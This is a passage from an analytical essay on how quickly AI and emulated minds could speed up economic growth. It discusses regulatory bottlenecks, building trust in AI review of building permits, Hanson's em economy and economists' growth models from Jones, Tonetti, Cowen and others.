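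AI Impacts cites an estimate by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that closing half of Germany's reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The benefit from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents was about $0.2 billion a year. In the United States, tighter and frequently changing safety rules had much of the effect that a ban had in Italy. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much.

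The American ban on supersonic flight over land dates from 1973, when researchers couldn't say how loud a sonic boom people would accept. The FAA proposed take-off and landing noise limits for new supersonic aircraft in 1990, but withdrew them in 1994 because it wanted more research. In June 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban by 3 December, but his order did not remove the procedure for changing the rule. The FAA published its proposal on 2 July 2026, seven months late, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026).

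AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* studies nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, and describes how strong social norms and enforceable rules together keep restrictions on them in place. Opponents can point to memorable accidents for decades afterwards. Regulators take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong, but get little credit for a success and are rarely held responsible when a refusal does harm. Restrictions also reinforce themselves. Builders who complete few reactors don't learn to make them cheaper or safer, which makes the next reactor harder to justify.

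Fading memories of Chernobyl may partly explain why Italy changed its mind about nuclear power. In a June 2026 survey, about 55 per cent of Italians supported new kinds of nuclear plant, and support was strongest among those too young to remember the accident. If restrictions fade as one generation replaces another, faster minds would do little to speed that up. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine also made Italians more worried about energy supplies, so age is not the whole explanation.

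These cases are weaker evidence that people will keep human steps. AI Impacts acknowledges that much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air for the public, so no single company could collect it. The gains from supersonic flight over land are uncertain, since Concorde was expensive to run even on the ocean routes where it was allowed to fly fast. A firm that drops a two-week review collects the gain itself immediately. Dropping a review is also easier to hide than building a reactor, because the firm can keep the reviewer but give them too little time to read. A dramatic accident could still create a lasting demand for human control, especially if the public can see which step was missing.

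### Trust as a cycle of its own

People usually delegate more to someone after seeing how earlier decisions turned out. Suppose a city wants to be confident that an AI system makes a serious mistake in fewer than one in 1,000 building permits. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n approvals in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p, so the city needs roughly 3,000 approvals without a serious mistake. But it must also wait long enough for mistakes to show:

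time to build trust = time to collect the cases + time for failures to appear

At 300 permits a month, collecting the cases takes ten months. If serious faults take five years to appear, the city has its answer after almost six years. Ten cities of the same size could pool their cases and collect them in a month, but they would still wait five years for the faults. If the developer releases a new version every six months, the record will by then cover a system ten versions old, and the city must decide how much of that record applies to the current version.

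It may also be hard to get the evidence for removing a human step without first removing it. AI Impacts notes that opponents of geoengineering experiments cite the lack of evidence that geoengineering is safe, although this evidence is missing partly because opposition has stopped the research. A city could likewise refuse to delegate permit decisions to an AI without a track record that only delegation would create. The city could instead have the AI assess each plan while a human examiner still makes the decision. This is safe, but it mainly measures how often the AI agrees with the examiner. If the examiner rejects a plan that the AI would have approved, the plan isn't built and the city can't learn which of them was right.

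Old cases are the best shortcut because their outcomes are already known. An AI system could assess 20 years of past plans in an afternoon, and the city could check whether it caught the ones that later caused trouble. The test is only fair if the system's training didn't include those outcomes. The test also can't show what will happen once designers discover what the system tends to miss and adjust their plans accordingly.

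Simulation can replace some of the waiting where the physics is well understood. For example, engineers can calculate how a steel frame will behave in a storm. A formal proof could show that every bedroom on a plan has the exits the building code requires. Neither method can show that the builder will follow the plan. The FAA's proposal allows operators to use modelling to show that their aircraft are quiet enough, but the agency expects the first generation to need flight tests. Later aircraft might need fewer if the models predict the results of those tests well.

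### A building permit in New York

New York City has tried removing a human check from building permits. An owner must hire a licensed engineer or architect to prepare the plans, and an examiner from the city's Department of Buildings normally reviews them. Under self-certification, the engineer or architect affirms that the plans comply with the law, and the department skips the review. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Internal Audit Review of Professionally Certified Building Applications* (2003), the department's procedures require it to audit at least 20 per cent of these plans.

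The table compares both arrangements with a possible AI check. The durations, in days, are invented.

| Step | Full human review | Self-certification | AI check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for an examiner | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| First check | 2 | 0 | almost 0 |
| Architect corrects the plans | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Wait for a second check, and the check itself | 15 | 0 | almost 0 |
| Paperwork | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 62 | 1 | 3 |

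Examining the plans takes only two or three of the 62 days. If the AI refers the most difficult tenth of plans to a human examiner, and these take 13 days because the queue is now short, the average permit takes four days. That saves 58 days per permit, compared with 61 for self-certification.

Self-certification saves slightly more time, but it gives up the independent check before construction starts. In 2008 the department objected to 727 of 869 self-certified plans it had recently checked, or 84 per cent, according to a New York Post report cited in Insurance Journal's *‘Self-Certified’ NYC Building Plans Rife With Violations* (2008). The objections may have ranged from trivial to serious, so a more telling figure is that 41 per cent of the 600 self-certified permits for new buildings audited in 2006 drew a warning that the city might revoke them, as Architectural Record reports.

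At that rate, 410 of every 1,000 such permits would deserve a warning. An audit of a random 20 per cent would catch about 82 of them and miss the other 328. Full review would presumably also raise objections to many plans, but the architect would correct them on paper, whereas after self-certification the same objections may come when the walls are already built.

The later checks also proved hard to maintain. CityLand's *Audit Faults Buildings on Self-Certification Program* reports that a comptroller's audit found the department had checked far fewer applications than its rules required. In 2016 the New York City Comptroller told the department to set audit targets that reflected the public safety risks of the violations it was finding. But the city did gain a stronger deterrent through a law, reported in American City & County's *Locals reform, reject lax building rules*, that allows it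 to suspend or revoke the self-certification privileges of professionals who knowingly or negligently submit false or non-compliant plans.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. In the 1980s the city approved a Manhattan tower that was 12 storeys too tall for its zone, and the top 12 storeys eventually had to come down. An AI check would still provide an independent review before construction, and it could cover every plan instead of a fifth of them. But a single AI system could repeat one mistake in every building in the city, whereas human examiners make different mistakes from one another. It might also approve a plan that satisfies the code but contains a danger the code's writers never imagined, which an experienced examiner might have noticed.

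The city would need to phase in the four-day permit. It could spend a month testing the system on old plans, six months running it alongside examiners, and a year letting it approve small projects such as new kitchens. After these 19 months it might extend the system to factories. If the pump manufacturer then got its permit in four days instead of six months, its cycle would fall from 37 months to about 31. Faults that take five years to appear would not have shown up by then, so the city would have to keep inspecting finished buildings for years after permits sped up.

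## How long would a transition led by emulated minds take?

The cycles examined so far all involved people, as patients, officials, customers or readers. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes an economy in which ems fill most of these roles, so fast minds deal mainly with other fast minds. He estimates that this economy would double every few weeks, compared with about every 15 years for today's world economy, and that the em era would last a year or two. But someone would first have to build an em, and for some time afterwards people would still own the factories, land and power stations that ems need.

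### Scan, model and hardware

An em needs a scan of how one brain's neurons connect, a model of how neurons respond to signals and change with experience, and hardware to run the model. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the causes of behaviour inside the brain, from a simulation, which need only reproduce the behaviour. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation of her would recall the memory or report that it had none.

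The table shows how far researchers have come with five animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All, in about ten individuals | About half |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All | Tens of thousands |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex | About 1 million |
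| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly unchecked | A tiny fraction |

Researchers published the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, yet nobody has built a faithful emulation of the worm. The diagram shows which neurons connect but not how each one behaves, which researchers must learn by recording activity in living brains. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) therefore names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

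Hardware is further along. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons) describes a 2024 project at Fudan University that simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). It ran at 1/120 of human speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. The researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own brains, but MRI is far too coarse to show single neurons. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later simulation of the same number of neurons with 100 trillion connections, again with wiring derived from MRI. Both projects show that a computer can hold a network the size of a human brain, but neither network is a copy of anyone's mind.

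Schons optimistically guesses that the first human emulation will arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but says it could easily take another 20 to 50 years. He also expects it to combine data from many brains, so it would not be a copy of any particular person. Hanson's economy depends on copying people who are already very good at their jobs, whereas a generic emulation would first have to learn a profession, though only once.

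AI could shorten the wait, but Schons doubts it would do so dramatically, because the work consists of dozens of interdependent physical steps. Neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature, and preparing brain tissue for the microscope takes weeks. Researchers would also want to test the whole process on mice before cutting up a human brain. Even if AI did all the thinking, half a year looks like an optimistic minimum.

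### How fast and how slowly an em could run

The cost of running an em should be roughly proportional to its speed. One processor can simulate many neurons by updating each in turn. With twice as many processors, each has half as many neurons to update, so the em runs twice as fast at about twice the cost. This works until each processor has only one neuron, after which only faster circuits can speed up the em.

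*Scales*, a chapter of Hanson's book, estimates how high that limit might be. A real neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest electronic circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program needs 10,000 of these cycles to work out whether a neuron fires, the calculation takes 15 billionths of a second:

0.02 seconds / 0.000000015 seconds = about 1.3 million

Signals also travel at least a million times faster in electronics than along nerve fibres. Hanson therefore considers a million-fold speed-up feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough. The 10,000 cycles are an assumption, and a more detailed neuron model would need more cycles.

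Today's machines are much slower than this. Suppose a simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond and its chips exchange signals after each step. At 100 times human speed, each step must finish in one microsecond. On the supercomputer that Feng and colleagues used, a single hop through the network takes 1.07 microseconds. Nerve signals in their simulation take about 76 steps on average to arrive, which gives the network more time to deliver them, but the quickest are due in the next step. A much faster em would need hardware that puts the simulated neurons closer together.

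The cost of memory limits how slowly it is worth running an em. Halving an em's speed halves its computing cost, but storing its mind takes just as much memory. Once memory makes up most of the total cost, slowing the em further saves little. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace 2015) reports Hanson's estimate that this point lies between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. At the middle estimate, an em would experience about three thousandths of a second per calendar year. These figures are based on the prices of ordinary memory and hard disks. A brain simulation on GPUs needs much more expensive memory, so on current machines, running an em slower than human speed might save little.

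### Bodies, distance and waiting

Faster ems need smaller bodies. An em running at 1,000 times human speed (a kilo-em) would wait nearly 17 subjective minutes for a human-sized robot's arm to make a one-second movement. Small limbs respond faster, so Hanson envisions kilo-ems with bodies about a millimetre tall. Many ems would have no physical body and would work in virtual offices.

Distance matters for the same reason. Two kilo-ems can talk naturally if they are within 15 kilometres of each other, because light makes the 30-kilometre round trip in a ten-thousandth of a second, which a kilo-em experiences as a tenth of a second. A reply from the opposite side of the world takes at least two subjective minutes. Ems a million times faster than people would have to be within 15 metres of each other. Fast ems would therefore crowd into a few dense cities, and the fastest would have the fewest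 others close enough to talk to naturally.

Running an em faster doesn't help while it waits for something slow. Suppose a kilo-em, which thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human, checks a cell culture once a day for 30 days and needs one subjective hour to interpret each reading. If it ran all month, its owner would pay for 720,000 subjective hours, or about 82 years, to get 30 useful ones. If it paused between readings, it would run for only 3.6 seconds a day, and its owner would pay for little more than storing its memory the rest of the time.

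An em could instead run at 1/24 of human speed for the whole month. The computing would cost the same, but each answer would take a day instead of 3.6 seconds. Slowing down makes more sense for an em that works all day with a slower partner, such as a human builder. Pausing also separates an em from its colleagues, who would live for decades during a month's pause.

### Why the economy might double every month

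Hanson's best-known argument for monthly doublings comes from economic history. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson 1998) divides the past two million years into hunting, farming and industry, each with its own steady growth rate. Each mode grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* puts the doubling time at about 900 years under farming and 15 under industry, a 60-fold speed-up. Hanson's essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* argues that industry is still approaching its full speed, a doubling time of about six years, which would make the speed-up 150-fold. *Phase Shifts*, a summary of the argument, gives a range of 150 to 300 for past transitions.

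If the next transition resembles these, the new doubling time is the current one divided by the speed-up.

| Doubling time under industry | Speed-up | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 60 | 3 months |
| 15 years | 150 | 5 weeks |
| 6 years | 150 | 2 weeks |
| 6 years | 300 | 1 week |

The answers differ by a factor of 12, but no new evidence about emulated minds explains the difference. Hanson's early post *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) gave an even wider range, from one month to four years.

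Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes Hanson's own two conditions: growth must really come in separate modes, and a new transition must resemble the old ones. Three modes give only two transitions, which is too few to tell whether a hundredfold speed-up is a regularity or a coincidence. The data for the earliest period are also poor, because Hanson had to rely on estimates of prehistoric population. He therefore writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode.

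The same history also fits gradual acceleration, and seems to fit it better than a jump between two steady rates. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long successive doublings of world output took from the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The next doubling took 20 years and the one after it was taking even longer, so the acceleration seems to have stopped around 1975. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* thinks the data are so bad that elaborate models may add little to an ordinary argument.

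Hanson's other argument is about factories and depends less on ancient history. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, he estimates that a machine shop today can make machines with about the same total mass as its own in one to three months. The economy can't double that fast now because new machines need workers, and people take about 20 years to grow up. An em economy could copy its workers as soon as it had built computers for them.

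The growth comes mostly from copying ems. Running one em at 1,000 times human speed costs about as much as running 1,000 ems at human speed, so switching to fast ems puts the same amount of thinking into fewer minds. Hanson calls it a myth that faster minds by themselves would greatly increase growth.

The figure of one to three months covers machines but not the building that houses them, the power supply or the mines. The fastest new factories in China take six to nine months to build. *The industrial explosion*, an analysis by the research organisation Forethought, tentatively estimates that with current physical technology and abundant AI labour, self-replicating robots could double in number in about a year. Hanson's one-month doubling time would require better manufacturing methods as well as cheap workers.

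### Ten months or ten centuries?

Some readers objected that the em era would be too short to matter, because ordinary AI would overtake ems within hours. Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He thought that, at past rates of progress, AI would need two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield. An economy that doubles every 15 years doubles 20 times in three centuries. If AI advances in step with innovation in general, it needs those 20 doublings however quickly they come. If ems arrive halfway through and the economy then doubles every month, the remaining ten doublings take ten months.

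Ten months could be a very long time for the ems. Hanson expects them to run fast enough to fit a career of at least a century into one doubling time, so that their training doesn't become outdated before they retire:

100 years / 1 month = 1,200 times human speed

Ten doublings of the economy would then contain at least ten subjective centuries. If the economy doubled only once a year, an em would need to run at 100 times human speed to fit a century-long career into one doubling, and the era would last ten calendar years. It would still contain ten subjective centuries, because Hanson ties the speed of the ems to the doubling time.

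He allows for error in both directions. Ems might help AI researchers by letting them inspect a working brain, but he doubts this would even double the rate of progress, so AI would still need at least five doublings. If half of the economy's growth came from making more ems instead of better technology, it would need 20. On his premises, the era would last between 5 and 20 months.

### A million researchers at a million times human speed

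The objection has a more precise form. Once ems are cheap, a company could run a million AI researchers, each 100 times as good as the average and a million times as fast as a human. People who argue this way compare that team with the thousand average researchers who, they say, were all the field had until then:

(1,000,000 × 1,000,000 × 100) / 1,000 = 100 billion

At that rate, three centuries of research would take a tenth of a second.

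Hanson replies that such a team would cost as much as a trillion ems at human speed. An economy that started with a billion ems would need to double ten times to afford it, even if every em worked on AI. This cost rules out the estimate of a tenth of a second, but it doesn't show that the em era would be long, because a company could shorten the era with far fewer researchers.

He also doubts that the researchers would be 100 times better than average, because star researchers owe part of their record to luck and to having chosen the right field. His doubt is reasonable but makes little difference, since removing the entire factor of 100 still leaves a billionfold speed-up.

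Diminishing returns matter more. Hanson says that where people have measured it, progress grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. Under that rule, the full 100 billion would still finish three centuries of work in about eight hours, but diminishing returns become a serious obstacle when combined with the cost. Suppose AI needs another 150 years of research at the ordinary rate, and a thousand researchers would maintain that rate.

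| Time to finish | Speed-up needed | Researchers needed at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 180 | 32 million |
| 5 months | 360 | 130 million |
| 1 month | 1,800 | 3.2 billion |

An economy of several billion ems could spare 130 million of them but hardly 3.2 billion, so the em era would last months, not hours. But the rule comes from counting human researchers and may understate the effect of speed, since a fast mind can finish a chain of reasoning that extra copies can't split among themselves. On the other hand, AI experiments also take computing time.

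Hanson's remaining objection is that fast ems would speed up most other fields too, so AI would not get far ahead of the rest of the economy. The evidence in earlier sections counts against this. Faster thinking speeds up mathematics and software projects far more than drug trials or factories, and AI research is closer to software. If AI research sped up four times as much as the average field, the ten remaining doublings would shrink to two and a half.

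### The premises that events have overtaken

Hanson's estimate that human-level AI would take several centuries has held up worst. He informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their subfields had come in 20 years, and they typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human level. Slate Star Codex objected that formal surveys of AI researchers gave less than 50 years, and that Hanson hadn't asked any neuroscientists when brain emulation would be ready.

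AI systems now write most of the code at a leading AI company, carry out research tasks that would take a skilled person days, and have produced hundreds of formally checked mathematical results. Nobody has faithfully emulated a worm. Hanson expected ordinary AI to be less than halfway to human level when ems arrived, which looks very unlikely if the first human emulation is at least two decades away. A reader commented under the blog post that it is "past time to declare that this post has aged badly".

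If capable AI comes first, ems will have to compete with it, probably at a much higher cost. Ems could then lead the transition only if something, such as an international ban, held ordinary AI back for decades. Hanson's points about cost and diminishing returns still apply, because AI researchers need computers too.

### While ems depend on people

If such a ban held and ems came first, they would start out in an economy that people own and run. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain would take about 20,000 GPUs, even with the simplest model of a neuron. If renting a GPU costs $2 an hour, an em at human speed costs $40,000 an hour. To compete with a skilled worker who costs $200 an hour, ems would have to become 200 times cheaper, which takes about 15 years if the cost halves every two years. Supply would also be a problem, because 40 million such GPUs would run only 2,000 ems.

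The first phase will be more sudden if computers are already cheap when somebody completes the first good scan and model, because a firm could then run thousands of copies almost at once. If the scan and model come first, investors and lawmakers have years to prepare while hardware gets cheaper.

Investors might move quickly. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) argues that investment is normally limited because people want to spend part of their income now. If ems earned enough, people would invest nearly everything they had, and only the world's total wealth would limit growth. But more money wouldn't get a chip plant built in a month, because human crews would still have to build it, and ems would have to wait for them however fast they ran. Forethought's account of industrial growth likewise begins with a phase in which AI directs human workers, before robots replace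 them.

Changing the law could take just as long. The first scans would destroy the brain, so many countries would have to decide whether anyone may volunteer. They would also have to settle whether an em is a person, who may copy it and who pays for its mistakes. The EU needed 250 days for an urgent amendment that mostly moved deadlines, and these questions are much harder. Lawmakers could consult ems, but voters would need time to decide whether to trust the ems.

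Customers limit growth in this phase too. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion*, which studies how fast factories could multiply if labour were free, asks who would be "buying a car every other day". While people are the final customers, an economy that doubles every month would soon produce more than they want. The reply in the same discussion is that factories can expand to supply other factories. This works only once the factories' owners care more about expansion than about what people buy.

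In Hanson's account, past transitions to a new growth rate took less than one doubling time of the old economy (*Brain emulation economies*, Angle Journal, 2015). By that pattern, the first phase would last less than 15 years. If hardware costs began to fall only when the first emulated mind was ready, their fall could take all of that time.

### When ems deal mainly with ems

In the later phase, ems run the firms, operate the robots and buy most of one another's products. The table assumes that ems work at 1,000 times human speed and need as much subjective time for each decision as people do.

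| Step | With people | Among ems |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating a contract | 3 months | 2 hours |
| Passing an urgent law | 250 days | 6 hours |
| A four-year term of office | 4 years | 35 hours |
| Building a factory, at best | 6–9 months | Little change without new methods |
| Finding faults that take five years to appear | 5 years | 5 years |

Negotiation and lawmaking no longer cause delays, so the physical steps take up almost the whole cycle. The em economy could avoid some of these steps by making things that don't last. Hanson expects ems to put up buildings quickly from standard modules and replace them sooner than people do. If a building will stand for only one year, its builders don't need to find out whether it would develop a fault in its fifth.

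Energy limits are harder to avoid. If ems used 1 per cent of the world's electricity when the monthly doublings began, and their use doubled with the economy, they would need more than the whole supply after seven months. Hanson thinks ems could use special hardware that needs much less energy for the same amount of thought, but a tenfold improvement would postpone the shortage by only a little over three months. After that, the economy could grow no faster than it could build power stations or find further energy savings.

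Transport would also seem very slow. A three-week sea voyage lasts 57 subjective years for a kilo-em, and the economy grows by about 60 per cent while the goods are at sea. Ems would therefore make most things locally, so each city would need its own chip plants and many other kinds of factory before it could double on its own.

The economist Bryan Caplan doesn't believe any of this growth will happen. In Econlib (2016), he writes that the world economy will never double in a year, much less in a month, because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. He also worries about violence, because ems live through years in a single day, so even a small risk of conflict in each em generation adds up quickly for humans. Kilo-ems would go through 40 generations of 25 subjective years in a calendar year, so a 1 per cent risk per generation would mean about a 33 per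 cent chance of at least one conflict that year. This assumes that the danger grows with subjective time, but some causes of war, such as a shortage of land or power, would build up at the speed of the physical economy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asks in the comments what infrastructure would be impossible to double in a year, even with the most advanced technology. He has in mind machines that build things molecule by molecule, which don't yet exist. Caplan's list doesn't name a specific bottleneck, so Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about technology. But a government can still refuse land for a power station, however advanced its design.

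Such refusals would keep growth slow only if nearly every country joined in. Suppose one country with 2 per cent of world output let ems build freely and had enough energy and materials to double its output every month. It would be producing more than the rest of the world combined in less than six months, which is less time than the EU took to pass its amendment.

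## How fast could AI change an economy that still has human-paced steps?

AI will probably arrive before ems, in an economy where people still own the firms, sit on the committees and buy most of the products. Estimates of how fast AI would change such an economy differ widely. Tyler Cowen expects it to add half a percentage point a year to growth, while in one simulation growth becomes unlimited within six years. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about which work only people can do, and for how long.

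### When one task holds back the rest

A restaurant with a thousand times as many recipes and the same cook serves about as many dinners as before. The cook is a weak link, a necessary task that improves slowly and so limits the output of the whole. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For two kinds of work, A and B, it is:

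output = (a × A^((σ − 1)/σ) + b × B^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

A and B are amounts of work, each set to 1 today, and a and b are their shares of spending, which add up to 1. The elasticity σ (sigma) measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. It is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of A to B when the relative price changes by 1 per cent. If σ is below 1, both kinds of work are essential, and even an infinite amount of A produces only finite output.

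At an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents equal −1. If AI then multiplies A by s while B stays the same, the function becomes:

output = 1 / (b + a/s)

This has the same form as Amdahl's law, with b in place of the fixed share f. But f is a share of time and b is a share of spending, and the two can differ greatly. A 60-day comment period takes up much of the time needed to make a rule but costs almost nothing, so it would have very little weight in a weak-link model.

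In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) applies the idea to software, which makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, infinite software would raise output by only about 2 per cent (1/0.98). The table shows how much the result depends on the elasticity. Its second row shows the effect of infinite productivity in all the thinking work that people could do remotely on a computer, which receives roughly a third of GDP.

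| Work with infinite productivity | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.7% richer | 2% | 6% | No limit |
| Cognitive work (33% of GDP) | 14% richer | 50% | 238% | No limit |

These gains leave out what happens to the people who used to do the work. If σ is 0.3 and half of all labour is cognitive, infinite productivity in cognitive work alone would make the economy less than a fifth richer. Retraining half the workforce would take years, but if everyone replaced moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, labour on those tasks would double and, by the same formula, the gain would be about 48 per cent.

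### Extending seventy years of automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use this approach to estimate how much automation contributed to past growth, and then simulate the future. Their main data cover American private business from 1950 to 2023. They also study agriculture, computers, motor vehicles, retail trade and software.

No official statistics record when machines took over each task, so the researchers had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one by different dates. It estimated that machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023.

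Machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks. If firms had kept using machines only for the tasks they did in 1950, at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation were half the estimate, the minimum gap would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The paper is also marked as preliminary. The evidence for an elasticity below 1 is stronger. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but the share of American business income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent, as we would expect when cheap computing can't replace other inputs.

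In the simulations, new ideas improve the machines, firms automate more tasks, and the richer economy pays for more research. The two main scenarios differ in how fast machines improve.

| | AI continues past automation | All industries automate like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
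| Income | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

No real economy can have infinite income, so the last entry only marks the point where the model breaks down. The numbers also vary a lot between versions. In Jones's slides from May, the faster scenario starts at 4.7 per cent and reaches 13 per cent by 2040.

Jones and Tonetti also vary the share of tasks that machines can never do. If that share is 3 per cent, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. In the slower scenario, this makes no visible difference for 75 years because plenty of other tasks remain to automate. In the faster one, it determines whether growth explodes before 2060. So a law that reserved a few essential tasks for people would matter much sooner if automation were fast.

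AI could do harm quickly even if the whole economy gains from it slowly. Jones points out in an essay with the same title as his talk that damaging a single link can do a lot of harm, for example if somebody used AI to hack the financial system.

### Is past automation a good guide?

The first difficulty is that Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks. They treat a new method as another way to do an old task, as when a tractor replaces an ox and plough. But firms can also redesign production so that a task disappears. A company that sells a program online, for example, no longer has to put discs in boxes. AI can also add human tasks, such as checking its output, so allowing the list to change wouldn't always give faster growth.

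Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model has only one general stock of ideas. Each new idea in the model improves machines across all tasks, whereas real companies have a strong reason to aim research at whatever is holding them back. This is a good point, but the data already partly reflect such targeting, since firms have always tried to automate expensive work. Once AI did most of the research, though, firms could aim much more of it at a bottleneck than before.

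Coey also notes that the single stock of ideas cannot represent AI that specifically improves AI, and suggests adding "digital workers" as a third input alongside people and machines. The equations already let machines replace people completely at a task, so digital workers would speed up growth only if their number or ability rose faster than that of ordinary machines. This seems likely for office work, since copying a trained system is much cheaper than building a truck. Coey concedes that such extensions are far easier to suggest than to build.

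The largest disagreement is about how general AI will be. Past machines took over tasks one at a time. A loom, for example, could weave cloth but not sew it. The data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they barely cover systems that can learn many tasks. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work likely to need people for decades, including running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If general-purpose robots could do most manual work by the early 2030s, rewiring would no longer be a weak link, and the low elasticity would matter much less. Parents might still want a person to run the kindergarten class, however good the robots were.

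Even the scenario based on computers may therefore be too slow if one system can learn most jobs. But the model leaves out delays that would slow automation. It counts a task as automated as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply, with no five-year wait to find out whether the machine's work was safe. Such waits slowed past automation in the data, so the slower scenario includes them indirectly. Anyone who assumes much faster automation has to explain what would shorten these waits.

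### Cowen's slow half of the economy

Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, expects these delays to persist. He believes that AI systems will become very capable, but that much of the economy will use them late or badly. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he estimated that government, healthcare, education and charities make up roughly half of the American economy, but stressed that he was guessing the figures. He thought it would take perhaps 30 years to replace the organisations in these sectors that fail to use AI.

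Slow sectors also tend to become a larger share of the economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed that a string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago. As other work becomes more productive, wages rise everywhere, including for musicians, so their performances become relatively expensive.

Suppose half of the economy grows by 20 per cent a year and the other half by 2 per cent, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Total growth starts at 11 per cent. After ten years, the fast half's output has become so cheap that it accounts for only about 16 per cent of spending, and total growth has fallen to 5 per cent. After twenty years, its share is below 4 per cent and total growth is 2.7 per cent, although the fast half is still growing by 20 per cent a year.

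Cowen also argues that human bottlenecks matter more as AI improves. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the rate of approval would limit how many drugs reached patients. According to an article in *The Economist* quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he extends the point to energy, data, regulation and "human stupidity". He also expects political opposition once people see AI changing the world they raised their children to live in.

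He calls his estimate of an extra half percentage point of growth a year "very much a guess". He has kept to it. *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), a post from June, describes a talk in which he put growth at about 2.5 per cent instead of 2. After 40 years, that would make the economy about 22 per cent larger than it would be with 2 per cent growth.

Patel replies that cost disease depends on a shortage of workers. If AI can do barbers' and nurses' work, barbershops and hospitals can have as many workers as they need, and the slow sectors speed up too. Cowen answers that other inputs would then become scarce. For instance, much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, even though the knowledge needed to supply it is not scarce.

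Patel's other example is China, which grew by about 10 per cent a year for decades. Cowen replies that it started from about $200 a head and was catching up with richer countries. Catching up explains where the technology came from, but China also had to build the factories, train the workers and change the laws, the steps that are supposed to keep growth near 2 per cent. Its growth doesn't show that a rich country could do the same, since a rich country has more existing buildings, rules and owners to work around.

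Cowen's estimate of half a percentage point looks too low for the early years. If half of the economy gained nothing, the other half would need to grow only one point a year faster to raise overall growth by that much, and Cowen expects less regulated industries to adopt AI very quickly. In the example above, the fast half adds nine points to growth at first but less than one after twenty years, so his estimate fits the end of that period much better than the beginning. It could still be right if fast industries depend on slow ones from the start, as a drug company depends on its regulator.

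Cowen adds that growth has stayed close to 2 per cent through great changes in technology, and that investors weren't pricing in a rapid transformation when he wrote in early 2025. The growth record is the stronger evidence. Electricity and computers did not lift American growth above its trend for long, though neither could do research.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse start from research instead of output. They estimate that the world's human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers needed to match it, was growing at least 25-fold a year when they wrote in March 2025. Each year, efficiency gains let the same chips run about ten times as many AI researchers, and the supply of chips grew 2.5-fold.

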